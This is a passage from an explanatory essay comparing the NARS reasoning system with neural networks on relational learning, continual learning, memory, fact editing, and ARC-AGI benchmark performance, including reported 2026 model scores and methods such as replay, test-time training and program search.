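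3. *Testing.* It had to relate the B symbols to the C symbols, which it had never done before, and got no feedback.

NARS answered every test trial correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Johansson and colleagues had made this possible by adding a mechanism called *acquired relations*. When NARS succeeds by matching X1 to Y1 under the cue SAME, the mechanism records a statement that X1 and Y1 are the same. Ordinary inference then replaces the particular symbols with variables. One rule NARS formed this way was that if one thing is the same as a second, and the second is the opposite of a third, then the first is the opposite of the third.

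This is a stronger kind of generalisation than ONA showed in the games, because a rule learned with one set of symbols gave correct answers for another. But the experimenters had taught the general rules directly in the first phase, so the test measured whether NARS could apply them to new symbols. *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (Johansson, 2025) treats this kind of training as a fair model of human learning because, according to Relational Frame Theory, people also acquire such skills from many taught examples before they can extend them. This defence is reasonable, although a child's examples are much messier than four blocks of error-free trials.

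Offering only two options also made the test easier. If one option is the same as the sample, the other must be the opposite, so NARS could have passed by treating "opposite" as "different". A third, unrelated option would have distinguished the two meanings. Johansson and colleagues list other limits: the relations were simple and abstract, real data would be noisier, and they had not formally analysed whether the new mechanism always draws sound conclusions.

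The theory also predicts that relations change what things mean to people. Suppose a newcomer to a coffee shop hears that espresso is stronger than an americano, which is stronger than a café au lait. If they find the americano bitter, they will expect the espresso to be more bitter and the café au lait to be milder. Johansson derives such effects on paper from the rules of NAL, for relations of sameness and opposition, and leaves experiments to later work.

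These studies belong to a series that enables a little more of the logic for each harder task. Reasoning about time and action was enough for conditioning. Generalised identity matching, in which the system matches identical symbols it has never seen, also needed abstraction, and the relational tasks needed acquired relations as well. Johansson had argued in advance, in *Machine Intelligence as Generalized Relational Operant Behavior*, that the harder relational tasks would require more than reasoning about time and action. The series is useful because it ties each ability to a particular part of the program, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

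The same/opposite experiment did not include a reversal. Swapping the meanings of the two cues halfway through would be a demanding test, because a general rule gathers evidence from every pair of symbols that fits it. Given how NARS calculates revisions, such a rule should be among its slowest beliefs to change, whereas a person could recognize the swap from a single correction.

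## How neural networks take in new information after training

In the cart-pole study, the actor-critic learner lost its first skill as it practised the second, but its network was tiny. Proponents of NARS claim more broadly that a trained network of any size cannot take in one new thing without retraining, and that retraining damages what it had already learned. Researchers call this problem *continual learning* and published a great deal about it in 2025 and 2026.

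Suppose an accountancy firm moves from Mill Street to Station Road, and the old address appeared many times in a language model's training data. The model's users now need it to give the new address, stop sending people to Mill Street and work out which bus they should take. Developers can try to achieve this by adding the new address to the model's input, saving it in a store of notes or changing the model's weights.

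### Why training on new data overwrites old skills

Training the toy network on a black swan also changed its score for geese, because the two shared a weight. Such interference does little lasting harm during a language model's original training, because the examples arrive in mixed order and later ones correct the damage. When developers train only on new material, the training no longer includes the older examples that would correct it.

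*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measured the effect in Qwen3, Alibaba's open language model, by training it on one set of questions after another. Its accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from about 77 per cent to 44 per cent after it was trained on medical exam questions, although nothing in those questions contradicted the maths. Training only on examples that called for moderate changes to the weights reduced the drop to 2.5 percentage points, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the training method.

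Part of the damage sits in one place. The last layer of a language model has a row of weights for each word or word fragment, which helps to set how likely the model is to produce it. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced most forgetting to the rows for words that rarely appeared in the new text. A likely reason lies in Adam, the usual training algorithm, which changes each weight by

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

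Here *m* is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, √*v* is their typical size, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a gradient is tiny but always points the same way, *m* and √*v* are nearly equal and the weight takes a full-sized step. Training on Korean text, for example, produces tiny gradients that consistently lower the scores of English words, and Adam magnifies them. For a gradient of 10⁻⁶, raising *ε* from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ makes the step 100 times smaller. In the seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion weights, raising *ε* for the last layer alone removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting.

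Some apparent forgetting may be confusion about the task. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study which concluded that further training skews a model's inference about its task but leaves the ability in place. It also lists losses on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, that vary from about 2 per cent in one study to 10 per cent in another.

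Forgetting may also matter less in large models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that earlier research was misleading because it used small networks. Developers already train large language models in stages on very different material, from web pages to exercises with rewards, and this would not work if each stage erased the previous one. This is a good argument that forgetting is not inevitable, but developers choose the material for each stage and check the results, and a system that learns on the job has nobody to do this for it.

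### Putting the new fact in the context

The quickest way to give a trained language model new information is to add it to the input, for example as the sentence "the firm moved to Station Road in March". For each word it produces, the model computes how much to draw on every earlier word, so it can use the sentence immediately and, like NARS, needs only one report.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests whether language models improve over a long series of related problems. In one of its six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have cryptic names. It may run up to 15 trial queries per question and scores higher the fewer it needs, so remembering what the names mean helps. Halfway through, the experimenters rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of that knowledge false.

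To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system both with its history and afresh on every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with history − score afresh) / (maximum score − score afresh)

A system that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent. The highest gain was 25.4 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only its full history in the context. More elaborate arrangements usually did worse. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the gain was 20.1 per cent using full history, at about $18 a run, and 8.6 per cent using software that maintained a "playbook" of lessons, at about $63.

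Frontier models therefore learn from experience in this setting, but they achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues also found that the models kept mistaken early beliefs after feedback showed their answers were wrong. These models date from early 2026, and their successors use experience better.

### Notes and external memory

Information that needs to outlast a conversation has to be stored outside it. With *retrieval*, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's request and adds them to the input. With *external memory*, the model also writes to the store as it works. According to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), the difficulty with external memory is that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

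*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's test of how Claude models keep notes while playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an old model, wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, recorded battles and minor characters indiscriminately, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and rules it had tested, and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. Newer models are better at most things, so their notes may not explain the whole difference.

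To fix bad notes, the company uses "dreaming", a process that rereads the logs of past sessions when the system is idle and corrects or reorganises the notes. In one run, Claude recorded the wrong position for a building and kept walking into the same trap. Dreaming compared the note with the original log and rewrote it, and Claude then got past the obstacle. NARS cannot do this because it keeps a summary of its evidence, not the observations themselves. If it misread an observation, it can only outweigh the mistake with new evidence.

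A stored note also doesn't help if the search misses it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a test in which a system had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries before it saw the task. The right rule was among those six on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

Outdated notes can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, and one with no memory scored 0.31. The accountancy firm has the same problem, since a store that holds both addresses may return the wrong one. A person or program has to mark the old note as out of date.

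### Further training with old data mixed in

Developers can resume training to put the new address into the weights. The standard protection against forgetting is *replay*, which means mixing examples of the old material with the new so that training keeps correcting errors on the old material too. According to *MSSR* (2026), replay has become the practical choice for language models because it changes only the data. One rival method has to estimate how important each of billions of weights is, and others require more computation or complicate the model's design. The main drawback of replay is that developers need the old data, which the makers of many models have never released. When developers have some of that data, replay combines well with other measures. Together with the change to *ε*, it removed 79.8 per cent of the forgetting in a Qwen model trained on Korean text in *A Deafening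 Silence*.

Ordinary web data can provide replay by accident. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models on web pages crawled after each model's original data ended. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the addresses had appeared in earlier crawls, so the models saw much old material again. Five of the six improved on questions about recent news, and five improved on questions about older news. Average scores on 13 general tests changed by no more than 0.01.

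This is strong evidence against the claim that updating a network has to make it worse overall, but weaker evidence that nothing gets lost. On true-or-false questions about older news, OLMo2-7B, one of the larger models, went from wrong to right on 26.0 per cent and from right to wrong on 9.3 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 8.2 and 8.5 per cent. Some of these changes must be guesses that happened to flip, but a developer cannot tell in advance which answers will change.

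The method also works on large amounts of text. Öncel and colleagues trained on at least 6 billion tokens, or word fragments, from more than a year of web pages. One firm's change of address would not justify a run that large, so the new address would have to wait for the next update. But frequent updates are practical where new data arrives in batches. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance, over five years in which the company introduced 25 product configurations. Continual-learning methods predicted better than simple further training and other baselines, and reduced indicators of maintenance cost by more than 40 per cent.

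### Editing a single fact

Researchers have also tried to change one fact directly. One layer of a network multiplies an input vector *k* by a matrix of weights *W*. Fact editors treat *k* as a key that stands for the firm, and *Wk* as the value stored under it. To replace that value with a new one, *u*, the simplest edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (*u* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying this by *k* gives exactly *u*, so the edit succeeds in one step and needs no training data. For another key *q*, the output shifts by *u* times *k*ᵀ*q* / *k*ᵀ*k*. If that ratio is 0.2 for the solicitors next door, their entry shifts by a fifth of the firm's change. Methods such as ROME choose the direction of the edit more carefully to reduce this spillover.

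Methods for editing a trained network can still damage what it already knows. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested editing methods at Meta. They checked whether the model learned the new fact, whether it still knew the fact later, and whether its unrelated answers stayed the same. Edits made with one method, ROME, lasted at all 13 settings, but unrelated answers got worse at every one. Another method, LoRA, trains small extra matrices beside the frozen weights. It learned the new facts in all six settings that Zhao and colleagues selected, but failed the other two tests in all six.

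Editing does even worse with conclusions that depend on the edited fact. *SUIT* (2025) made 100 single edits about well-known subjects, then asked questions whose answers should also have changed. Three editing methods scored between 0.26 and 0.50 on questions that start from the new value and go one step further (for the firm, this might be which river runs near its office). All three scored zero on questions that reach the edited fact through a different subject (for the firm, this might be where its receptionist works). An edited model can therefore give the firm's new address and still place its receptionist in Mill Street. On facts that follow from the edit by logical rules, such as which firm has its office in Station Road, the methods scored between 0.19 and 0.26. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls this the most difficult part of the problem.

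### Changing the weights during use

Some newer designs let the model help update itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Given a new passage, the model writes a "self-edit" consisting of training examples and sometimes training settings. A training program uses the self-edit to update the weights, and the updated model's score serves as the reward for training it to write better self-edits. This could help with related conclusions, because the model's training examples can include consequences missing from the original report, such as the new bus route. The changes to the weights are lasting, so they bring back the risk of forgetting.

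In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) treat a model as several learning processes nested inside one another. Some weights change quickly in response to new input, while others change slowly and protect older knowledge, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The Google team's model, HOPE, beat standard networks on several benchmarks, though it had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less", and that people still have to prepare its data.

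In 2026 much of the work focused on *test-time training*, in which a model adjusts some of its weights while it handles a request. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds small "fast weights" to chosen layers. The input serves as training data, because the model can compare its prediction for each next word with the word that follows. A single calculation updates the fast weights before the model starts to answer.

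The results so far are uneven. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) found no fixed method of this kind that worked broadly. A learned policy that chose when and how to update nearly doubled performance, adjusted for the computation used, over a model that did not update. Zhao and colleagues compared 24 schedules that made the same number of updates in different layers of one model, and its accuracy on a retrieval test ranged from 19.7 to 34.2 per cent. Some methods also reset the weights after each input, so they help a model process a long document but do not let it retain the information for later conversations.

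### One moved office, four ways

NARS handles the move by revision. Suppose it has 20 units of evidence that the firm is in Mill Street, all positive, which gives a truth value of (1.00, 0.95). A user then reports that the firm is no longer in Mill Street and is in Station Road. Each statement has the usual confidence of 0.9, equivalent to nine units of evidence. Revision changes the truth value for Mill Street to (0.69, 0.97), and Station Road gets (1.00, 0.90). Their expectations are 0.68 and 0.95, so NARS answers "Station Road" when asked where the firm is. If asked whether the firm is in Mill Street, it still leans towards yes.

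The result is worse if the user mentions only the new address. Nothing in the logic limits a firm to one address, so Mill Street, the old address, keeps its expectation of 0.98 and ranks above Station Road. NARS can avoid this if it has learned that firms move out of one office when they move into another, or if the user enters the report as a dated event.

NARS can also keep outdated conclusions. Suppose it had earlier deduced, with a truth value of (1.00, 0.86), that the firm is near the river because Mill Street is. Repeating the deduction after the move gives (0.69, 0.60). Because the two conclusions share evidence, NARS keeps only the one with the higher confidence, which is the outdated one, until new evidence arrives or the program needs the space.

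| Method | Old evidence | What else it disturbs | Cost | Related conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARS revision | Stays as part of a total, 29 units in this case | No other stored belief | A few sums | Change only through further inference, and old ones can survive |
| Context | Stays in the weights, and in any earlier messages | Nothing outside the conversation | Little, but the model has to process the note with every request | The model can work them out as it answers |
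| Memory store | Both addresses remain unless something removes the old one | Later tasks, if a search returns the outdated note | One note, then a search each time | The model can work them out if the search finds the note |
| Fine-tuning | Leaves traces in the weights but no count | Other facts and skills, though replay limits the damage | A training run and fresh tests | Unreliable unless the training examples state them |

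Experiments with real changes of fact show the same difficulty. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating the same small version of Qwen3 with facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and also tested facts that had not changed. One method, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, learned the most new facts, but it scored only 0.24 out of 1 on them, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Another method trained the weights while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Of the methods that make lasting changes to the weights, only reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, improved on the new facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones.

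The ranking changed in a second test, where the models had to predict from company filings whether a share price would rise. The signal was weak and noisy, and reinforcement learning got worse with training. The method that stayed close to its earlier answers did best on future years, at about 62 per cent. NARS revision, which also averages new evidence with old, has the same strength and weakness.

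### Is a notebook learning?

Much of the dispute is about whether methods that leave a model's weights unchanged count as learning. An article in *Transformer* compares a model with saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. He can consult the clues, but he does not become a better detective. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". NARS proponents can add that notes do not change how the model reasons, whereas NARS stores both facts and skills in the same memory.

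The other side judges a system by what it does over a long task. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The gain measure of Asawa and colleagues suits this view, since it tests only whether experience improves later work. Notes can produce such improvement. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a model had to carry out chains of linked steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent, but success on ten-step chains was close to zero with or without it.

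The notebook objection also applies to NARS, since its rules and control routines are fixed and only its memory changes. If a fixed program with a changing memory can learn, then in principle so can a frozen network with a good memory. However, NARS attaches evidence to every entry and updates it by rule, while a language model relies on its own judgement about what to write, trust and delete. That judgement comes from training, which is probably one reason Sonnet 3.7's notes were so much worse than Fable 5's. A frozen model can add to its notes, but its note-taking skill improves only when its developers update the model.

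Keeping the weights frozen hardly matters when the new information is a fact such as an office move, because a note is enough. It matters more for skills that are hard to write down. Some mistakes also come from the weights, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes test-time methods that correct misconceptions that no amount of extra reasoning with frozen weights can fix.

### The leading laboratories in late 2026

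Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic introduced dreaming as a research preview in May, in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), and described the wider memory system in November. 杨 notes that this system does not change the model's weights. The system does work better than it did. On the database task from *Continual Learning Bench*, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down untested guesses, while Opus 5 was the first Claude model to test a rule, record it and use it later.

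Google's Nested Learning does change weights, but on models that were tiny compared with Google's products. When asked, its lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it was enough to solve continual learning. Meta's paper, by Zhao and colleagues, presents a way of evaluating updates, and none of the editing methods they tested performed best across models and benchmarks. None of these papers describes a leading commercial model that keeps updating its weights from its users' conversations.

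Technical difficulty is only part of the reason to keep a released model's weights fixed. The publication *Transformer* points out that if a model kept learning, malicious users could teach it to be racist. It also reports a warning from the computer scientist Yejin Choi that earlier safety tests might no longer hold for such a model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this loss of certification is a bigger drawback than the computing time. A released model's benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. A company that trains a firm's new address into the weights has to consider testing the whole model again, whereas it can read, correct or delete a note containing the address.

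## Learning unfamiliar tasks from few examples

A trained language model can pick up a firm's new address from one sentence in its input. An unfamiliar task is harder because the learner has to work out a rule from a few examples and then apply it to a new case. Supporters of NARS and other critics say neural networks do badly at this because they need a lot of data and fail on problems unlike those in their training. Whether networks need a lot of data depends on which data you count. *Pretraining data* are the huge collections of text and other material that developers use to build a network. *New-task data* are the few examples the finished network sees for an unfamiliar problem.

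### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a designer can program it in or a system can gain it through enormous practice. If one person plays good chess after 50 games and another after 5,000, most people would call the first a better learner, even if the two end up equally strong. A fair comparison also has to account for what each knew at the start. Case and Danger stress efficiency in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* because a program with unlimited resources could solve any task by brute force.

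Chollet's definition is close to Wang's, which also separates a skill from the ability to acquire skills. Wang counts even a failed attempt to use experience as adaptation, whereas on Chollet's proposed measure a system that adapts badly scores low. Chollet is mainly concerned with limits on experience, while Wang also considers limits on time and memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* comes somewhat closer to Wang's view by plotting each system's cost against its score.

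Chollet and Mike Knoop set up ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, in 2024 to run the tests. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the "before" grid into the "after" grid. A puzzle might show three grids of scattered shapes, each next to a copy in which only the largest shape is left. The solver must then produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid.

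No two ARC puzzles have the same rule, so test-takers can't prepare by memorizing rules. The rules use only basic ideas such as counting, movement and simple geometry, which most people learn as children. ARC Prize allows two guesses per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, leaves out puzzles that brute force can solve and usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle.

The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, between two and ten untrained members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by people, but a typical person would not get them all right.

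ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. This is much closer to the situation Wang describes, in which information arrives a piece at a time and the system has to act on it.

ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles secret. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, under agreements that the companies will not retain the data, and reserves a fully private set for its contest. It concedes that some of the semi-private puzzles may leak over time.

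### Scores in late 2026

For years these puzzles were good evidence for the critics. Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 per cent, after training on the public practice puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent by the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize. Two leading models of spring 2026 scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

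The situation changed within months. The first three columns of figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last comes from Faisal's (2026) *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's end-of-year announcement.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
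| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize's table does not label the set-up, but its ARC-AGI-3 figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match Faisal's figures for runs where the model kept its reasoning between moves. Some smaller models do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

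High scores no longer need a giant data centre at test time either. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) entered the contest with a freely available language model that ran offline on limited hardware. It scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and, on a single graphics chip, 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The model's weights were not trained on the test games. Instead, each agent tested ideas in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable code to files. Both scores are from the public leaderboard, but the best scores on the fully private puzzles were similar, at 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Leaked answers therefore can't explain much of the improvement.

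### Memory between moves

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which uses OpenAI's software, the model's private reasoning stays available from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

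| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights were identical in both columns, so the whole gap comes from the information the model received at each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the amount of text the model produced to a sixth.

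OpenAI stands to gain from the higher figure, but Astra's results support the company's account. When its reasoning was kept, Astra did almost as well at the lowest effort setting as at the highest. There should be little private reasoning to keep at the lowest setting, but the score there still rose from 35 to 97 per cent, so the fuller history of moves probably helped too.

The results show that a network with frozen weights can learn an unfamiliar game from experience, but that most of this learning is in the record, not the network. If part of the record is removed, much of the skill is lost. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up, where the model has to decide what to write down. Wang would probably agree, since he expects an intelligent system to manage its own memory. OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their reasoning available, as they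 do in its products, so the standard set-up tests them under unusual conditions. People don't have to write themselves a note before every thought either. Scores on the standard set-up are rising anyway, from Astra's 62.7 per cent in September to Fable 5.2's 81.2 per cent in November.

NARS has no such divide, because its memory is part of the program. But it keeps only totals of evidence, so it can't check a rule it forms on move 200 against moves 1 to 199 unless it happened to store suitable beliefs at the time. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's prize for research papers. According to Faisal, they instead gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. The full history is better for a short game with a hidden rule, while NARS's totals make more sense for a system that has to run for years in a fixed amount of memory.

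### Fewer actions than people

ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions a player takes, which is a fairly direct measure of how much experience it takes to learn the game. About 500 members of the public played before the launch, and ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. If anything, the comparison favours people, because the median leaves out those who gave up or failed. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

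So the criticism that deep learning needs too much data is out of date if we count only data from the new task, at least for games like these. Astra's computing is still expensive, though. Its 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts. Every Astra run also cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for one evaluation. And because the games are turn-based, nothing changes while the model computes its next move, so Wang's real-time requirement remains untested.

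Astra's notes are relevant to the older debate between symbolic AI and neural networks. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to one of the mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote small programs to model the game, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, called this vindicating, but added in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. A network that writes down explicit rules and drops them when they fail is doing something NARS's supporters have said a general system must do.

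### Which data to count

ARC Prize doesn't limit the computing or money spent on pretraining, and its scores don't account for either. A model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles gets the same credit for a correct answer as one that has seen none, even though Chollet's definition requires his measure to control for prior experience. The puzzles are meant to avoid this problem by relying only on knowledge that everyone has, but that doesn't make two systems equally prepared.

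Some researchers have tried doing without pretraining. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. The training data included the test puzzles' worked examples but not their answers. ARC Prize gives figures for CompressARC and another small network, which has seven million weights.

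| System | Learning material before the test puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | Very large general collections | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Seven-million-weight network | Puzzles of the same kind | About 45% | About 8% |
| Vakde's network | About 1,000 puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | None | About 20% to 34% | 4% |

The systems were tested on different sets of puzzles, so small differences between their results mean little, but these differences are very large. Much of a language model's ability to learn a new puzzle from three examples comes from its pretraining. Systems without general pretraining are also improving quickly. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, but doesn't say how many practice puzzles it needed. Vakde regards learning efficiently from little data as the most important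 problem in AI and thinks ARC is still a good test of it if language models are excluded.

Which way of counting is right depends on the purpose. If pretraining takes *D* words and people then use the model for *N* different tasks, each with *d* words of examples, the data per task is

*D*/*N* + *d*

If, for illustration, ten trillion words of pretraining are spread over ten billion tasks, that comes to 1,000 words per task. Someone sorting out an unfamiliar spreadsheet can use a model that has already been pretrained, so only *d* matters to them. *D* matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand how a child learns so much from so little, and the critics are right about that. It also matters where little relevant data exists, for instance in an unfamiliar physical environment. NARS starts with *D* close to zero, which helps it only if its *d* stays small as tasks get harder.

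### Outside the training data

It is harder to settle whether networks fail outside their training data, because almost any success can be attributed to similar training examples. *ARC Prize 2025* argued that the reasoning of leading models was limited by what their knowledge covered. Vakde points out that every concept needed in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in the practice puzzles. The evaluation puzzles therefore test whether a solver can combine familiar ideas in new ways, and good scores are much weaker evidence that it can handle ideas it has never met.

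*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) reports an experiment that controlled what the training contained and compared two approaches on ARC-type tasks that called for new combinations. The first was test-time fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model's weights to each puzzle's examples. The second was a neural network that builds a program, guided by the results of running it. The program builder was better at composing new solutions. Ouellette concluded that fine-tuning helps mainly by drawing out knowledge the model already has but fails to use. The experiment predates the big jump in scores, and its result is evidence against test-time fine-tuning rather than neural networks in general, since the program builder also used one. Leading models now routinely write and test programs when their software allows it.

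The games Astra played have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### AlexNot and the search for short programs

Case and Danger built AlexNot in 2026 to see how far a system can get without pretraining or a neural network. It writes small programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and keeps the ones that best compress the examples. An evolutionary search varies the promising programs, guided by hand-written pattern detectors for basic ideas.

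A simplified calculation shows why compression helps. Three "after" grids of 10 × 10 cells in ten colours take about 1,000 bits to list cell by cell. Suppose that a 60-bit program reproduces all three exactly, while a 40-bit program gets five cells wrong. Correcting a cell takes about 11 bits, to specify which cell it is and what colour it should be, so the shorter program needs about 97 bits in total, which makes the 60-bit program the better choice. A program that merely stored the three grids would also be accurate, but it would take about 1,000 bits and be no use on a fourth grid.

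AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. That is just above the third-place score of 12.6 per cent in the 2025 contest and a little over half the winner's 24 per cent. Case and Danger describe it as on a par with the top three, but those contestants faced private puzzles. The low cost is more impressive, since the contest allowed 20 cents a puzzle. People can also read AlexNot's programs and see why it gave an answer.

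AlexNot reached 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard when combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. Case and Danger take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. It is some evidence, but because the contest allows two guesses per puzzle, any two solvers that fail on different puzzles will usually score higher as a pair. The winning score in 2026 was 91.25 per cent, so AlexNot is best seen as a demonstration of how few resources explicit rules need to solve some puzzles.

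Hand-built structure can also be brittle. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) describes a solver that combines a purpose-made programming language with neural-style guidance about which program to try. It solved 13.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles and 3.5 per cent of the evaluation puzzles.

### AXIOM and built-in ideas about objects

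AXIOM (2025), a system from VERSES that learns to play games from screen pixels, tests the value of built-in assumptions in a different setting. It contains no neural network. In each frame it picks out objects, sorts them into types by colour and shape, and matches their movement to a library of motions such as falling or bouncing. It also records what happens when objects meet. AXIOM updates an existing category when an observation fits it and starts a new one when the observation is too surprising. It later merges categories if a single one explains the data better. It plans by simulating possible futures and favouring those expected to bring reward or information.

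AXIOM learns incrementally in the way NARS aims to. It processes each observation once, stores no old ones for retraining, and makes no gradient steps.

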